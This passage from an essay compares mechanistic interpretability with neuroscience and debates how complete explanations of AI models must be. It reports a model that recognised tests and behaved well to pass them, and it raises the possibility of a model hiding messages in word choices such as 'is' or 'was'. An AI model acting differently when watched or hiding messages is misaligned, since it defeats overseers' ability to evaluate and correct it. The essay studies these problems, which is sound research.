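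Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on model internals at Redwood Research, objected that interpretability can be useful even if people can't understand everything a model does. Researchers don't have to know how a model chooses between "is" and "was" to get some evidence about whether it is lying. Krueger called this almost trivially true, but he thought researchers would probably need to know how the model makes that choice to determine whether it was lying.

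Both could be right. A researcher who finds a reliable sign of lying can catch some lies without studying how the model handles grammar. But if a model could encode a hidden message in whether it writes "is" or "was", nobody could rule out deception without examining the parts that determine which word it writes.

Lawrence Chan, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, conceded that there may be no account of a powerful model that is faithful, complete and understandable to people. He thought the main reasons to study models' mechanisms were to put bounds on their behaviour and to help weaker AIs understand stronger ones. Scott Emmons took "bounds" to mean a guarantee about the worst case, and asked how anyone could know that the part they didn't understand wouldn't invalidate it. He also doubted that understanding a model counts as interpretability if only another AI understands it.

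In answer to the second point, Neel Nanda said he didn't mind whether people understood a system directly or with help from weaker AIs, provided that they understood it well enough to make systems safe. He would consider it a strong success if researchers could trace any behaviour to a combination of understandable pieces, though he thought this was probably not possible. This would be a kind of completeness, because researchers could explain whichever behaviour they were asked about.

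Compact proofs, which assume the worst case for whatever an explanation leaves out, later partly answered Emmons's first question, but only for very small models or single layers. A guarantee about a large model still depends on an untested assumption about what the explanation leaves out.

### Brain scans, edge cases and a change of aim

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, likens the goal to a precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's workings. He expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years. But the scan he has in mind requires less than a complete explanation. It would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, and Anthropic's goal for 2027 was to "reliably detect most model problems".

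He also argues that interpretability isn't all or nothing, because each advance makes it easier to diagnose a model. In one exercise, a team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is good evidence that the tools can help, but we can't learn from it how often they miss flaws that nobody planted.

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the approach of explaining models in mechanistic detail. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. A large model's weights can fill terabytes, so a paragraph seems unlikely to capture what they do. A short explanation would also tend to leave out the unusual cases where dangers often lie. They recommend starting with patterns of activity spread across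 many neurons, and note that models often keep much of their behaviour after researchers remove whole layers.

This is a strong argument against a short explanation of everything, but a weaker one against a long explanation that people consult one question at a time, as engineers do with a chip's design. A coarse description can also miss unusual cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott also say the returns from interpretability are roughly zero, which Christopher Potts disputes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He says, for example, that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another kind of language model.

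In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) let the level of completeness depend on the purpose. Monitoring a single kind of behaviour may require understanding only a few components on a narrow range of inputs, while formally verifying that a model is safe might require understanding the whole model on every input. Even a detector too crude to distinguish the parts that cause deception from those that merely recognise it can be useful, because it can flag both.

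Nanda, who led Google DeepMind's team for studying models' mechanisms, became more pessimistic. In an interview with Wiblin for the podcast 80,000 Hours (*Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*), he said the most ambitious vision of interpretability was probably dead. He saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want. Nanda (2025) then explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* why his team had changed its aim.

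Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes choosing a problem that matters for safety and measuring progress on a related task that researchers can test now. It lists obstacles to complete reverse-engineering such as self-repair, the complexity of models that use tools over many steps, and the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's activity into features. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had measured how accurately they reproduced activity, but nobody knew how to interpret a smaller but nonzero error.

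The team's main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used just one pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of activity associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted this pattern from the model's activity, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

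Google DeepMind concludes that partial understanding can be enough, and it was clearly enough to expose a misleading test. But the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the rate outside tests may not be 8%.

OpenAI continued to support work on the ambitious aim. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes this work as "a very ambitious bet" that could eventually explain behaviour more completely. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who worked on those models, makes a personal case for the aim. He compares it to using a debugger on a program rather than printing a few values and guessing what went wrong. He argues that researchers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working.

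One reader replied that answering even a single question about an AI perfectly requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the network invalidates the answer. Emmons's question therefore applies to completeness on demand as much as to a full description. The reader had once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but self-repair and attention heads that push the output away from the right answer had made them less optimistic.

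Google DeepMind's approach has critics too. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that if researchers judge interpretability by whether it beats simpler methods on a task, they will keep the work that improves the score, which may not be the work that improves understanding. A reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the practical uses of their theories. But the DeepMind team doesn't ask everyone to stop reverse-engineering networks. It calls its own approach one bet among several, and it allows correct predictions about a model to count as success.

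### Why the aims differ

The two fields try to explain different amounts partly because they have different access to what they study. An interpretability researcher can read every weight in a network, so explaining them all at least sounds possible. A neuroscientist who records one neuron in a thousand often has to treat the rest of the brain as input or noise.

Interventions are also much easier in a network, and as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, the results are perfectly reproducible. Each lesion in an animal requires an operation, and the animal may adapt or die. A difference between two trials may come from the intervention or from a change in the animal's attention, hunger or movement.

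These advantages make a complete explanation easier to attempt, but whether people want one depends more on how they plan to use it. A model of steady gaze is useful even if some unknown region could disturb the gaze under rare conditions, while a company deciding whether to release an AI system may care most about how the system behaves under rare conditions.

Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that safety requires understanding how a system works as a whole. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary testing hadn't predicted this error, but researchers could easily explain it once they found neurons that responded both to pictures of things and to their written names.

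A few neurons were enough to explain this mistake, so the example supports looking inside the model but doesn't show that researchers have to understand all of it. They would need a broader account to show that CLIP had no other weaknesses of the same kind.

Neuroscientists sometimes need similar assurance. A surgeon about to remove a piece of cortex wants to know that the patient's speech doesn't depend on it. Like the claim that a model contains no mechanism for deception, this is a claim that something is absent. But the surgeon has to check only one piece of tissue, whereas the AI company would have to check a whole network.

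### Shared rules, and an exchange of methods

Whatever their aims, researchers in both fields draw conclusions from similar evidence. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose five principles for doing this, all of which depend on how researchers take their measurements:

1. Treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
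2. Distinguish information that a system contains from information that it uses.
3. Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
4. Work out how the parts depend on one another, as well as what each one does.
5. Check what stays the same across conditions and versions of the system, then reconsider the choice of unit.

The finch, mouse and self-repair experiments described earlier are among their examples. They support the first principle with recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still decode features of a task after excluding every neuron that was selective by itself. For the fifth, they describe sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same kind of activity. The individual features varied from one autoencoder to the next, but the larger patterns they formed were reproducible. An explanation based on those patterns might therefore hold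 across autoencoders, unlike a list of features.

These principles would prevent many of the mistakes that researchers in both fields have made, but they mostly concern the parts an explanation already includes. Hu and colleagues recommend checking neighbouring levels, for example by asking whether a group of neurons still carries out a computation without its most selective neuron, but they add that the search needn't be exhaustive. A researcher could follow all five principles and still not know whether a region or head that the explanation leaves out makes a difference.

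*Trading places* describes how the two fields have exchanged aims as well as methods. Machine learning used to focus mainly on prediction, but now includes the search for circuits. Neuroscientists, who traditionally looked for causes, increasingly compare models by how well they predict brain recordings. Some are training "foundation models" on large amounts of neural data to make these predictions.

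Better prediction doesn't always mean a more complete explanation. The essay gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine and can also cause headaches. A program might use patients' headaches to predict who will improve, but treating the headaches wouldn't affect the improvement. Similarly, a model trained on recordings from the whole brain could predict very well without distinguishing the regions that produce a behaviour from those that merely vary with it. Neuroscientists were still divided in November 2026 over whether foundation models would help them understand the brain, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026).

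The essay is also pessimistic about what each field can borrow from the other. Besides the problems with localisation and circuit searches described earlier, the author notes that a simplified description of a network can fit the network's training data but fail on new data. The author concludes that these results should worry neuroscientists too, since they use the same tools on brains.

### Whether interpretability is more complete in practice

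Interpretability researchers have more ambitious aims, but they can still explain only a small part of any large model. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the researchers had found at most about 3% of them. Identifying a feature is also only a first step towards explaining how the model uses it.

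Researchers have done better with very small networks. Sharkey and colleagues describe one that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. Researchers discovered that it used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves, and this explains nearly everything the network does. But *AlgZoo*, a January 2026 post, presents models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had yet interpreted.

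The published successes may also make networks seem easier to explain than they are. Sharkey and colleagues use the term "streetlight interpretability" for research on behaviours that seem unusually easy to explain, after the joke about someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Attempts to explain arbitrary behaviours have been less successful. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which researchers spent months identifying the parts involved in one task. When the task's format changed slightly, those parts performed worse, so other parts were probably involved too.

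Neuroscientists also prefer manageable problems, such as how people hold a steady gaze. But the line-attractor model applies to any angle at which someone might hold their eyes, while the indirect-object circuit applies only to a narrow family of sentences. If completeness means covering a whole ability, the neuroscientists' explanation may be more complete.

Adding more circuits might not explain a whole network either. A mathematician who replied to Gao asked whether researchers could divide all the relevant inputs into small groups and explain what the network does with each group, yet find no single explanation that fits them all.

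Interpretability researchers have a clearer advantage in testing whether what they leave out matters. They can test a circuit with the rest of the network ablated, whereas nobody can remove the rest of the brain and run only the neurons that hold the eyes still. Gao reports that his team's sparse circuits passed a stricter version of this test, which replaced the activity outside the circuit with averages from ordinary text rather than from the task. Some of these circuits need only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, while the indirect-object circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each.

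The comparison isn't quite fair, because Gao's team trained new models to be easy to explain, while Wang and colleagues studied an existing one. Gao also admits that every current method scores zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones. But they can at least use those to measure how far an explanation falls short.
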